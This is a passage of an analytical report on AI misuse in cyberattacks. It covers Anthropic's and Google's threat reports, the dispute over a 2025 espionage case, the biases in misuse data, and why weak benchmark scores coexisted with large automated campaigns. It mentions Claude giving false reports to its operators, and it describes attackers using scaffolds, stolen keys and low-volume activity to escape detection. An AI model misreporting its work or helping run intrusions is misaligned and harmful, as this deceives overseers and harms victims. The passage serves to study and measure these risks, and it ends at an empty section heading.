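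The activist's campaign relied partly on a previously undocumented flaw, which he exploited with Claude's help on at least four websites. Anthropic concluded, however, that no operation in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. A newly discovered flaw of a familiar type could count towards Amazon's capability threshold without being a "novel strategy" under OpenAI's Critical threshold.

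The headline numbers from these campaigns are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Campaign | Published number | What it counts | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Those potentially affected | No firm count |
| Chinese espionage, November 2025 | Roughly 30 organisations | Targets | "A handful" |
| Russian-linked espionage, September 2026 | More than 20 organisations | Targets in planning, reconnaissance or live operations | Mail taken from at least eight |
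| Data-theft affiliate, September 2026 | More than 40 corporate tenants | Tenants whose access tokens the attackers copied | One provider, with data from about 200 customers |
| Chinese-speaking group, September 2026 | Roughly 50 organisations | Targets | Three described |
| French-speaking activist, September 2026 | 42 organisations | Targets | At least 14 |

Press coverage sometimes described organisations that had only been targeted as victims. CyberScoop's article on the November 2025 campaign opened by saying that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* likewise said the Russian-linked campaign "hit" more than 20, although Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans.

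The activist's success rate of one in three does not show that AI had improved, even though it looks better than the Chinese espionage group's rate. Political parties and small media outlets are probably easier targets than large technology companies, and the activist may have been less selective about what counted as useful access.

Autonomy is also a poor guide to harm. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. The company argues that AI mainly lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the possible gain about the same, so targets that were once not worth the effort become profitable. If so, AI may first increase the number of victims and only later, if at all, the damage to each.

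### Google's threat reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, publishes its own series of reports. The reports draw on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, and on misuse of Google's Gemini models, so their evidence does not depend on Anthropic's.

The first report in the series, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), was more cautious. It appeared on 5 November 2025, eight days before Anthropic's espionage report, and listed five malicious programs with new AI features. Google had seen three of them in real operations, and the other two were experimental. One of the three, which a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine, was the first malware Google had seen query an AI model during a live operation. The model produced short commands for collecting documents and information about the victim's computer.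 People had designed the rest of the attack, which was far less autonomous than the one Anthropic described.

The next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out in February and still emphasised attackers' productivity. It reported that they had used AI in the last quarter of 2025 to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware writing.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. There are no known victims, possibly because Google discovered the exploit and worked with the software's maker before any attack took place.

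Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained many tutorial-like explanations, followed a textbook style typical of AI output and included an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, which current models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. That makes discovery by AI plausible but does not prove it. Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so its finding is based on the code and not on records of their exchanges with a model. The exploit also required a valid login, which made it less powerful than many zero-days.

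In a report published on 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group described AI agents that ran large parts of an operation. According to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and used several AI agents to build and launch a large theft of login details. The attacker gave the agents instructions in advance. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the whole operation took less than six hours. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack against real targets.

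A report that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 16 November 2026 describes an AI system that turned newly released software patches into working attacks and launched them without human approval. Google found the system on a server that the attackers had left exposed, alongside data stolen from victims. The operators seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

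Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack AI ran from end to end, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The sentence Otto quotes from Google makes a narrower claim, that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which are the middle stages of an intrusion. Stolen data on the server suggests that the operation went further, but not that AI decided what to take. The attacks were concentrated on French websites, so a person may also have chosen the kind of target. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, a comment in the system's settings called it a "pilot", so the operators seem to have considered it a trial.

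Even on the narrower reading, this operation goes beyond the November 2025 campaign, in which a person had to approve each move from reconnaissance to attack. The operation used flaws that the software's makers had already disclosed and patched. Riley reports that Google expects attackers to find it more efficient to use AI to exploit such flaws than to search for zero-days. Thresholds that require new flaws could miss an operation like this.

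Google found that the AI tools used in such attacks currently give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After PHP's developers patched two flaws in the widely used programming language on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them.

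Elsewhere in the November edition, Google described attackers using openly available AI tools, built for security testing, to automate single steps of live intrusions. One intrusion was in the US aerospace sector. In another case, an attacker searched a wide range of Asian organisations for weaknesses between late August and early October. Riley also recounts a campaign, tracked by the security company GreyNoise, that hit hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws were disclosed. The attackers probably used exploits written with AI.

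On 13 November 2026, three days before Google's report, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these openly available tools since at least August. According to Markovic, the targets included organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. The warning supports the view that AI tools had spread among attackers, but the list of sectors does not show how many attacks succeeded or how much of the work the AI did.

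Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but the count does not distinguish flaws that attackers found with AI from those they found without it, and a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Security researchers reacted to Anthropic's espionage report with considerable scepticism. They most often complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it offered defenders nothing they could act on and that existing products could already detect the methods it described. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber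 espionage attacks*, pointed out that government agencies had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese espionage. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made a similar comparison with Volexity, a security company that provided indicators in its October 2025 report on suspected Chinese hackers using AI.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. Sharing them may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but it did not let anyone else test Anthropic's account.

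A second group of objections concerned what the AI had done. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa doubted the 90% figure and thought existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, agreed that the attacks were trivial but argued that critics had missed the important part, that AI had largely coordinated them.

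An error in Anthropic's first account gave the sceptics some support. Its web summary said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error mattered because Anthropic treated the pace of the operation as proof that an autonomous model was at work. Several requests a second is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can go much faster. Speed alone therefore shows that the work was automated, but not that a model made the decisions.

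Critics also found the results unimpressive. Murray linked the low success rate to Claude's false reports to its operators and questioned whether the attackers could have made the tool more reliable than usual. Anthropic did not give the exact number of intrusions or, for most of them, say what the attackers took, so readers could not judge whether the campaign succeeded by the standards of ordinary espionage.

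Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its models as powerful and its monitoring as effective, although a report that criminals and spies had misused its product was not obviously good publicity. Meta had itself released open models. Commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not make the account false.

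Some people also wondered why a Chinese state group would choose an American company's model, which the company could monitor. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the hackers might have wanted to attract attention.

Later evidence partly answers these objections. Anthropic changed its practice on indicators and published them for several cases in its September 2026 report. Those indicators identify later attackers, so they do not help anyone verify the 2025 campaign. Success counts became more precise in some cases, such as the activist's 14 of 42, but remained imprecise in others.

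The attackers' choice of Claude now looks less strange. The September cases include suspected state groups from two countries that used it over long periods, apparently because it was useful. The suspicion that Anthropic's report was marketing is also somewhat weaker. Google, a competitor with its own investigators, has described attacks with less human involvement than the one Anthropic reported, and the FBI, which does not sell AI models, has warned about attackers' use of AI tools.

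The attacks that Google and the FBI described make it much more plausible that AI could coordinate a real campaign. They do not confirm Anthropic's description of the earlier campaign, because they happened about a year later and the attackers may have had better models. The doubts about reliability were also partly right, since many of the exploits in October 2026 failed.

Easterly's questions about the division of labour remain open. Anthropic has not published the logs or the method behind its estimate of 80 to 90%, and no outside investigator has publicly reproduced it. The later cases make it reasonably credible that Claude carried out most of the individual steps while people approved the important ones, but the exact percentage is not a sound basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

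## How misuse data are gathered and what they can establish

Most public evidence of AI misuse, including Anthropic's espionage report, begins with activity on one company's servers. Staff there must notice, investigate and stop the activity, then decide to publish an account of it. Each step removes or distorts information, so the published cases are far from a random sample.

### From misuse to a published case

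A developer sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own models, and attackers may do other parts by hand or with a competitor's model. The developer may also misjudge who is responsible. The activist in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran his campaign for a month on stolen access keys, which made his activity look like the legitimate owners'. Another group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, so even criminals can be wrong about which model they used.

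Anthropic detects misuse through automated classifiers that flag suspicious activity and through investigations by its threat intelligence team. It also depends on outsiders, and first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. Conspicuous attackers are easier to detect. The volume of activity exposed the November 2025 espionage campaign, and a group that made fewer requests over a longer period would have been harder to find. Detectors also flag legitimate work by mistake, because security professionals have good reasons to test networks and write exploits.

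Once investigators have found an account, they can read what the user asked for and what the model did, but they know much less about what happened elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly observe an influence operation once it goes live, and that it then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. An intrusion leaves better records if the model itself ran commands in the victim's network, but those records may not show whether the attackers sold the data or whether the victim paid a ransom. Investigators sometimes have only the attackers' own claims about what they achieved.

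Banning an attacker protects victims, but the developer then can't learn whether the operation would have failed or grown, and the attacker may carry on with another company's model. Safeguards that block harmful requests immediately also limit what developers can observe. As these safeguards improve, a developer may record fewer harmful operations even if just as many people attempt them. A fall in published cases could therefore mean better safeguards, fewer attackers or a move to other models.

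Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic chose the September cases for being notable and new, so those cases make typical misuse look more dangerous than it is. Attackers whom developers fail to detect make the total amount of misuse look smaller than it is. These two errors don't cancel out because they concern different quantities.

### What victims and outside researchers see

Incident responders, who investigate breaches for victims, can study an attack regardless of which AI model the attackers used. They can often establish how the attackers got in and what they took. But a victim's records show logins and commands, and usually don't show whether a person or an AI agent was behind them.

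Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers, and covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon classes over 22,000 of them as breaches, meaning that an unauthorised party was confirmed to have obtained data.

Victim data are selective too. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that an attack enters the breach data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, the record met Verizon's criteria and a contributor had access to that record. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches, but that figure is not the probability that an organisation will suffer a ransomware attack. Because the data exclude failed attacks, even a large number of unsuccessful AI-written exploits would hardly show up in them.

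Verizon's analysts doubted whether victims could tell that attackers had used AI, so they worked with Anthropic to compare the breach data with the activity of 793 people or groups that Anthropic had banned. Phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a network, but it was the way in for 16% of breaches, the same as a year earlier. Verizon suggests that AI may not have made phishing more successful against organisations, though it could not measure fraud against individuals.

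A constant share is only weak evidence for that conclusion. If AI made every method of entry 50% more productive, breaches would rise but phishing's share would stay the same. The total number of breaches is also inconclusive, because Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk than before.

Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of the AI-assisted methods, and in the victim data, the share of breaches that began this way did rise, from 20% to 31% in a year. AI may have contributed, but organisations also fell behind on fixing flaws. The typical organisation had 16 to fix from a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11, and the share that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The breach data record how attackers got in, but not why that method became more common.

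Timing also limits the comparison. Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, before Anthropic disclosed its espionage case and most of the campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report took place. The data therefore cannot show how much harm AI did to victims in 2026.

Research on criminal communities is a third source of evidence. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), until the end of 2025 people in these communities used AI mainly to check for errors, look things up and replace copied code. Most of those who benefited were already skilled, while less skilled people got more use out of ready-made scripts than AI. From 2026, programming by describing the desired result to an AI became common, but only skilled people did it effectively. This evidence covers users of any model, including people no developer has banned. It is less informative about state hackers, who have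 little reason to discuss their work in these communities.

If attackers download an openly released model and run it on their own computers, the model's developer has no records to search and no account to ban. A victim may detect the intrusion without learning that a model was used. The public then learns of the misuse only by luck, as when Google found an AI attack system on a server that its operators had left exposed. Stricter enforcement by developers could push more attackers towards such models, and the developers' own data would then show a decline in misuse even though the attackers had only switched models.

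| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's records | What users asked for and what the model did | Other companies' models, and much of the final harm |
| Victims and incident responders | How attackers got in and what they took | Whether AI was involved, and attacks that failed |
| Research on criminal communities | Which tools people adopt and find useful | State groups and people who keep to themselves |
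| Exposed attacker servers | How a privately run system worked | Every operator who did not make that mistake |

### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic has also studied many more cases of misuse than it has published individually. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Verizon's 793 came from the first eleven months of the same work.

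The 832 accounts were only some of those that Anthropic banned for this reason. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques and did not publish how many they left out. This requirement probably favoured accounts with long, active use over those whose users asked a few questions and gave up.

For Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), researchers summarised the activity of each of 832 accounts, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories. Most people were preparing attacks, and 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a breached network. Many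 of the rest may never have got into a network, and others may have moved through one without Claude.

The catalogue also has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. A count of techniques would not have revealed what was unusual about the November 2025 espionage campaign, because the group used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium risk and fewer than several rated low risk.

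#### The risk score

Guru and colleagues therefore gave each account a separate score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat from the user, including clear intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for "vulnerability", which here means the risk of the interface and the model's capacity to enable the harm. Tools such as Claude Code get the most interface points because they can automate actions. The remaining 30 points reflect the actual or potential impact.

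Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Multiplying suits predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues instead added the three components, because they wanted to identify the cases that most deserve defenders' attention, including those in which one element is absent or unclear.

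One example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose this user gets 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. The scores add up to 50, but their product is zero. A determined criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim might get 30, 30 and 0, which add up to 60 but again multiply to zero. In both cases, the developer would want to know that its model had helped.

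Adding points can give very different cases the same total. An account with 60 points does not represent twice the expected harm of one with 30. Guru and colleagues also state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A developer therefore can't convert the scores directly into the deaths or financial losses that some safety frameworks use to define severe harm.

#### Skill and risk

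The researchers found only a weak link between an attacker's skill and the rest of the score. They removed the points for skill, to avoid comparing skill with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28. The square of that is about 0.08, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the remaining points. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

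Guru and colleagues conclude that people no longer need much skill to carry out dangerous activities with AI. That is plausible, but the weak correlation could have other causes. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who delegates most of the work may leave little sign of expertise. Grading errors also tend to weaken a correlation. In addition, the most skilled attackers may be missing from the sample, since they are probably better at avoiding a ban.

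The finding can be reconciled with *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which found that mainly skilled people benefited. The score includes potential as well as actual consequences, so an unskilled user can raise his score by asking for help with a dangerous step, even if he never completes it. To find out whether AI has made unskilled attackers more successful, researchers would need to know how many of those attackers' attempts worked.

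### Changed behaviour or better detection

Guru and colleagues rated 33.5% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1% in the second six months. They attribute the increase to people using AI for more harmful activities, particularly inside breached networks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Almost all of these accounts were in the medium category. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version of the data, or at most seven, had a High or Critical rating. The espionage group, which scored the maximum of 100, was an extreme case, and the study provides little evidence about how common such cases are.

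Better detection could account for the entire rise in the share of higher-risk accounts, from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second. The odds, or the number of higher-risk accounts divided by the number of others, rose by a factor of about 2.5, from about 0.50 (0.335/0.665) to about 1.28 (0.561/0.439).

The odds that an account in the dataset is higher-risk equal the true odds among all misusers multiplied by the ratio of two chances: the chance that a higher-risk account enters the dataset, divided by the chance that any other misuser's account does. If this ratio became 2.5 times as large, so would the odds in the dataset, even if no attacker had changed behaviour. A hypothetical population of 1,000 misusers shows how this could happen.

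| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk misusers | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of entering the dataset | 20% | 50% |
| Higher-risk accounts in the dataset | 40 | 100 |
| Other misusers | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of entering the dataset | 10% | 10% |
| Other accounts in the dataset | 80 | 80 |
| Higher-risk share of the dataset | 33% | 56% |

Better detection raises the share of serious cases only if it improves more for serious cases than for minor ones. If Anthropic had caught twice as many of both, the share would not have changed. If investigators had spent less time on minor cases, the share would have risen without any improvement in finding serious ones. Changes in detection and in behaviour could also both have contributed to the rise. If detection of serious cases improved 1.5-fold relative to minor ones, changed behaviour would have to explain a 1.7-fold rise in the odds,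 enough to take the share from 33.5% to about 46%.

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second (Anthropic, 2026). These totals cover bans for all reasons, so they don't measure how well the company detected hackers. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has updated its classifiers to find the highest-risk users, but they don't say when, and some of the changes may have come after the study period.

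Detection could affect the scores as well as which accounts are chosen. Classifiers supply part of the impact score, and Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind Anthropic's ratings. A more sensitive classifier could therefore raise the score for the same activity. A more capable model could also raise it, because the score includes the model's capacity to enable the harm. In that case, the danger might have grown because of the new model, even though attackers were trying to do the same things.

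A change of interface is a less likely explanation. About 80% of the users in the study misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only Claude Code, only the chat interface, or only direct access through their own software.

Guru and colleagues support their explanation with changes in how people used AI. Searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malware and other attack tools by 12%. This pattern fits a move towards live operations, but it is not independent evidence of one, because a developer that became better at catching people who run live operations would find the same pattern. The changes are also fairly small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the higher-risk share, and the typical number of techniques per account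 stayed at 16.

Lateral movement alone cannot explain the rise either. If each half of the year contained 416 accounts, the increase of 22.6 percentage points would represent about 94 accounts, but only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement in the whole year.

It is still likely that attackers had begun to change their behaviour by early 2026, since later reports from Anthropic, Google and the FBI all describe them using AI in live intrusions. The study does not show how large that change was, and the 22.6 points do not measure it.

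Anthropic could separate the two explanations with data it may already have. The simplest approach would be to run the same classifiers over random samples of activity from both halves of the year, score the results by the same standard and compare the shares. If the rise remained, better detection could not be the cause. This would require records from accounts that Anthropic did not ban, which it may not have kept and which raise privacy questions.

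Publishing more about the existing dataset would also help. To check whether the higher-risk share rose among accounts found by the same method throughout, outsiders would need to know, for each half of the year, the number of cyber bans, the number of accounts left out for lack of detail, and how Anthropic found each account. Separate figures for the three parts of the score would show whether the increase came from users, models or impact.

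Anthropic could measure its detection rate directly by having testers imitate different kinds of attackers and counting how many it caught. It could also estimate the rate from outside tips. If other organisations identified 50 higher-risk accounts and Anthropic had already banned 10 of them, the estimate would be about 20%, and a later set of tips would show whether the rate had improved. The estimate would be too high if outsiders tended to notice the same conspicuous attackers as Anthropic.

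### What an incident establishes

A well-documented incident proves that someone used a model for a real attack, whereas a test shows only that such misuse would be possible. The incident also shows that at least one safeguard failed, since the model provided help that its developer meant to prevent. Other safeguards may have worked, for example by detecting the attacker before they harmed more organisations. A single case does not show how many similar attempts the developer blocked.

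An incident, like a success in a test, sets a lower bound on ability, but the bound applies to the model, the scaffold and the people combined. The more often people chose the next step or corrected mistakes, the less the incident shows about what the model could do alone.

An incident cannot establish uplift by itself, because investigators never see the same attackers run the same campaign without AI. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but these don't show what the attackers would have done without a model. Suppose a group used a model to attack 30 organisations. If it would otherwise have managed five, AI increased the number of attacks sixfold. If it would have attacked all 30 anyway, AI did not increase the number, although it may have saved time.

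*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses "volume uplift" to mean AI's effect on the number of attacks, measured against a baseline. It uses "target uplift" to mean the extent to which AI lets attackers move on to larger and possibly better-defended victims. Misuse reports give the number of attacks or the type of victim, but not the baseline for either.

Without a comparison group, investigators can compare a known group of attackers' campaigns before and after it adopted AI, or check whether its attacks slow down after an AI provider bans it. Neither method isolates the effect of AI, because the group may have recruited people or changed its aims in the meantime, and after a ban it can switch to another model. RAND's trial had a comparison group, but it tested only people with little hacking skill.

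Incidents also do not show how common such use is. The 832 accounts leave out an unknown number of attackers whom Anthropic missed or who used other models. Even a reliable rise in detected cases would not show that a larger proportion of attackers had adopted AI, unless the total number of attackers was also known.

A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence that none occurred when the developer would probably have detected and reported them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers are seriously misusing a model. If the developer would detect and report such misuse within a year 90% of the time, a year without a report should lower the analyst's estimate to about 9%. If the chance of a report is only 20%, the estimate should fall to about 44%.

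Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos is moderately reassuring about misuse of those models on its own platform, which it can monitor, but it is not evidence that the models are incapable of such activity. When attackers run an openly released model privately, the chance that anyone reports the misuse may be close to zero, so even several years without a known incident should hardly change estimates of how often it happens.

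## Why modest test results and large-scale automation coexisted

In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on security puzzles and failed on all four emulated networks for which OpenAI published results. In the same month, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organisations, and in September it detected the espionage campaign against roughly 30 more. The scores and the campaigns involved different companies' models, so Claude may have been better at hacking than GPT-5. There is also some evidence for six other explanations.

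Why developers judged their models to be below a cyber threshold is a separate question from why the models did poorly on the tests, and some explanations answer only one of them.

### Known methods and weaker targets

Most thresholds describe harder attacks than the ones that took place. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the cyber thresholds of eight developers. Six mention previously unknown flaws, either as a condition or an example. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is an exception. Its threshold covers powerful automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage.

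OpenAI also limits its threat model to sustained operations with systemic effects, such as espionage or large-scale disruption. It treats phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse. The extortion of 17 organisations in a month could arguably count as either a sustained operation with systemic effects or conventional abuse.

The attackers mostly did not need anything new. The espionage group of November 2025 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and Anthropic wrote that the group's own software focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign that stole government data without depending on any particular software flaw, using AI agents that exploited weak credentials and badly configured systems. Such openings are common. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think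 tank CSIS, cites figures showing that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware.

This explains why a developer could reasonably place a model below its threshold while criminals were using a similar model to do serious damage. The low scores need another explanation, because the tests were much easier than the thresholds. OpenAI's puzzles were public, and its emulated networks did not represent hardened targets, yet GPT-5 did badly on both. The claim that the criminals' targets were weaker is also partly an assumption, because the espionage group got into major technology companies and government agencies whose defences Anthropic did not describe.

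### Scaffolds and human decisions

Tests usually measure what a model can do alone with fairly simple tools. The espionage group had built software that kept track of each operation, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. People approved the important steps and checked Claude's findings.

Three months after Anthropic described that campaign, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. According to OpenAI, the test covers coordinating an operation, choosing between routes, keeping to constraints and recovering from inconsistent system states. The espionage group's software and staff did much of that work for Claude. A model could therefore fail the test and still do most of the work in a campaign organised this way.

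OpenAI's cyber range provides more direct evidence that a little human help can determine whether an attack succeeds. In one scenario, earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them specific details that the attack required, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without that help. An attacker who could supply those details would have succeeded with a model that failed the test. Irregular's testers told GPT-5.3-Codex not to ask for hints, but it sometimes did, and a human operator could have answered.

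Dividing up the work has a similar effect. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, could reliably complete tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. If software or a person breaks an operation lasting several days into short tasks, such a model can do many of them.

Fairly modest improvements at every stage of an attack, or human help at one weak stage, can greatly increase how often the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has five independent stages and a model succeeds at each 70% of the time. It completes the whole attack 0.7^5, or 17%, of the time. Raising its success rate to 90% per stage increases that to 59%, which makes complete attacks 3.5 times as common. Now suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time at four stages but only 10% of the time at the fifth. It completes about 7% of attacks. If a person takes over the fifth stage and succeeds 90% of the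 time, the same model with no improvement contributes to a 59% completion rate.

Real stages are unlikely to be independent. An organisation with poor defences tends to be weak at every stage. If a model succeeded at each stage 90% of the time against half of its targets and 50% of the time against the other half, its average success rate per stage would still be 70%, but it would complete 31% of attacks instead of 17%. Errors can also carry forward. If a model wrongly reports that a stolen password works, the next stage starts from a false premise.

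This explanation has limits. Testers use scaffolds too, and they can now obtain ones like the attackers'. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of the scaffold from the espionage campaign. Human decisions also explain less about the attack system that Google described in November 2026, which found and exploited flaws without anyone's approval. For the 2025 campaigns, however, scaffolds and people probably account for more of the gap in scores than anything else. With their help, a model that could not finish an operation alone could carry out most of one.

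### Speed and the number of targets

A benchmark score is the proportion of tasks a model completes, while a campaign's success depends on how many victims it reaches. In the espionage campaign, Claude worked on several targets at once and kept a separate record of each. The operators needed little time for each target. Going by Anthropic's two timed examples, approving a break-in and a theft of data at each of the 30 targets would have taken between 3.5 and 15 hours in total. Checking Claude's false reports would have taken longer.

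Speed also helps attackers prepare. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for those flaws. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

Even a low success rate produces victims when an attacker tries enough targets. If an attacker using a model has a 10% chance of breaching each of 30 organisations, the expected number of breaches is three. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A tester might still call the same model unreliable after seeing it fail nine times out of ten.

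Independence here means that the result against one target does not change the odds of success against another. This assumption is doubtful because many organisations use the same software and suppliers. A single breach of a software supplier can expose many of its customers, about 200 in one case from Anthropic's September report and thousands in another. Failures can also happen together, since a developer that bans an attacker stops them from using the model against any target.

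Dependence does not change the expected number of successes, but it makes the outcome closer to all or nothing.

| 30 targets, each with a 10% chance of success | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 | 96% |
| Six groups of five, each group succeeding or failing together | 3 | 47% |
| All 30 succeeding or failing together | 3 | 10% |

These numbers illustrate the effect of scale and are not estimates for a real campaign. The 17% rate from the five-stage example would give about five successes in 30. That happens to fit Anthropic's "handful", but nobody has published success rates for each stage of the campaign Anthropic described.

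OpenAI had partly allowed for scale by measuring how consistently a model succeeds on CVE-Bench. By February 2026 it had also concluded that the most serious cyber risk is best assessed across whole operations or campaigns instead of single actions. Scale explains how an unreliable model could still be useful to criminals, but not how it completed any intrusion, because a model that always fails gets no victims however many targets it tries. Scale matters less to a spy who needs access to one particular ministry.

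### How hard testers tried

Attackers may have got more out of the models because they tried harder. Irregular and AISI both limited the time or tokens in their tests, whereas attackers can keep going as long as they have money and access. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a real case in which AI agents found an unknown flaw only after a day of failed attempts to break in.

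But testers also have advantages. They can switch off safeguards that attackers face, and they can repeat a task many times without anyone noticing. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded once in 12 attempts, which is a lenient standard. It also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a rule it explains in connection with its biology tests.

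Irregular pushed GPT-5.3-Codex hard in its main tests, so the model's failure on CyScenarioBench is hard to attribute to weak elicitation. More persistence might have raised some scores, but attackers' main advantage in 2025 seems to have come from how they organised work around the model. Weak elicitation therefore probably explains a small part of the gap between test results and real attacks, though testers would need to give the same model much larger budgets to measure its effect properly.

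### Newer models

Some of the surprise in late 2025 came from comparing new campaigns with old tests. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models could not pose severe cyber risks, and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign five months later. AISI's two estimates of how fast models were improving imply that by then the best models could handle tasks roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as in April. By August 2026, when the last of Anthropic's next set of cases took place, the same estimates imply tasks 4 to 11 times as long as in April 2025.

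Progress between the tests and the extortion campaign cannot explain why the tests seemed less alarming, because the tests were newer. Anthropic identified the campaign in June 2025, two months before OpenAI published GPT-5's 27% result. Claude may still have been ahead of GPT-5 at the time.

In 2026, tests began to show more capability than attackers were using. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in April, but the attackers in Anthropic's September report were still using weaker models. CSIS likewise found a significant gap between what models could do in a laboratory and what attackers were using. Improvements in models explain much of the difference between the judgements of early 2025 and the campaigns of 2026, but none of the difference between the extortion case and the tests published that August.

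### Overstated reports

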